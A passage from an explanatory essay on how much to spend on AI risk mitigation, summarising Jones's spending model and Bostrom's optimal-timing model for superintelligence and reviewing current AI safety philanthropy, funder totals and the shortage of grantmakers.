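| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

How much to spend on mitigation depends less on when transformative AI arrives than on how effectively the spending reduces risk. Jones gives a rough test for when a society should spend nothing. The test multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to avoid the removable risk (in years of GDP). If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount would be zero.

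Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on mitigation averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes, so Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. His results strongly support the claim that the problem could justify enormous spending, but they don't help much in deciding how much today's projects deserve.

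### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so delaying it could mean more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs this against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, and counts only people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people a longer life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

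Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety work lowers the risk but people keep dying. His formula amounts to launching as soon as the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the results for three rates of progress.

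| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting gains so little that people now alive do better if superintelligence is launched immediately, even at a 50% risk. Faster safety progress makes waiting worthwhile. With a starting risk of 50%, speeding up that progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the wait and lowers the risk at launch. Even someone who wants superintelligence soon therefore has reason to support spending on mitigation.

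Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of the cases he considers, the best pause lasts from months to a few years. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects.

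Bostrom's result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. If their lives count, a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a very long delay, as he argued in 2003. Jones also leaves them out in his main case. The two papers don't conflict, because Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend. Someone could accept both and favour heavy spending with a short delay.

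In Bostrom's model, old and sick people also have a good reason to want superintelligence sooner. Hoping to live to see it can therefore be a sound reason to build it faster, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence will arrive early.

### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, covers 13 funders whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Those totals count some money twice and rely on estimates, such as $250 million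 from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published a list of its grants. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Funders now spend more dollars a year than Cook and Corlouer advised. The model started with $4 billion for AI risk, so spending 5% to 35% a year meant $200 million to $1.4 billion. But that starting figure is badly out of date. Cook based it on about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the model came out.

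AI companies have since created far more wealth than FTX destroyed. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If 15% of that goes to AI risk, the share Cook assumed, about $55 billion is available, and spending of $1.85 billion is 3.3% of it. Funders may therefore be spending about the same share of their capital as in 2022, even though the amount is many times larger.

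That 3.3% is very rough, because donors may choose a different percentage and can't yet spend much of the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market listing in November. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

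The new money also depends on the value of AI companies. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. If AI shares rise as AGI gets closer, funders will have more money when they need it most, which is a reason not to spend everything now. But a crash could wipe out that money, as happened with FTX, and donors who own AI shares may not want to pay for work that would restrain the companies. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this conflict by donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, as Manifund notes.

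Some of the models' other inputs are also out of date. When Cook and Corlouer published, 2030 was eight years away, so their column for a 2030 median now suits someone with a median of about 2034. Ord's 2038 falls between their first two columns, while Lifland and colleagues expect AGI sooner than any column allows. Cook also assumed that after a late warning, doubling the money would produce only 3.5% more research. Now that AI is speeding up research, a funder might be able to buy a lot of safety work late by paying for computing power. That is another reason to hold some money back, but only if people can trust the AI doing the work.

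Jones's conclusion that society spends too little still stands. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, or roughly 160 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to spend in 2026. Including government and company spending would narrow that gap, but probably not by much.

Neither Dickens's model nor Cook and Corlouer's includes the number of people who can find and check projects, which now seems to be the most important limit. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can tell them where. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but even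 on these figures, raising yearly spending from $1.85 billion to $10 billion would take about 80 to 270 more grantmakers. Funders who want to be able to spend quickly after a late warning need to start hiring and training grantmakers before it comes.
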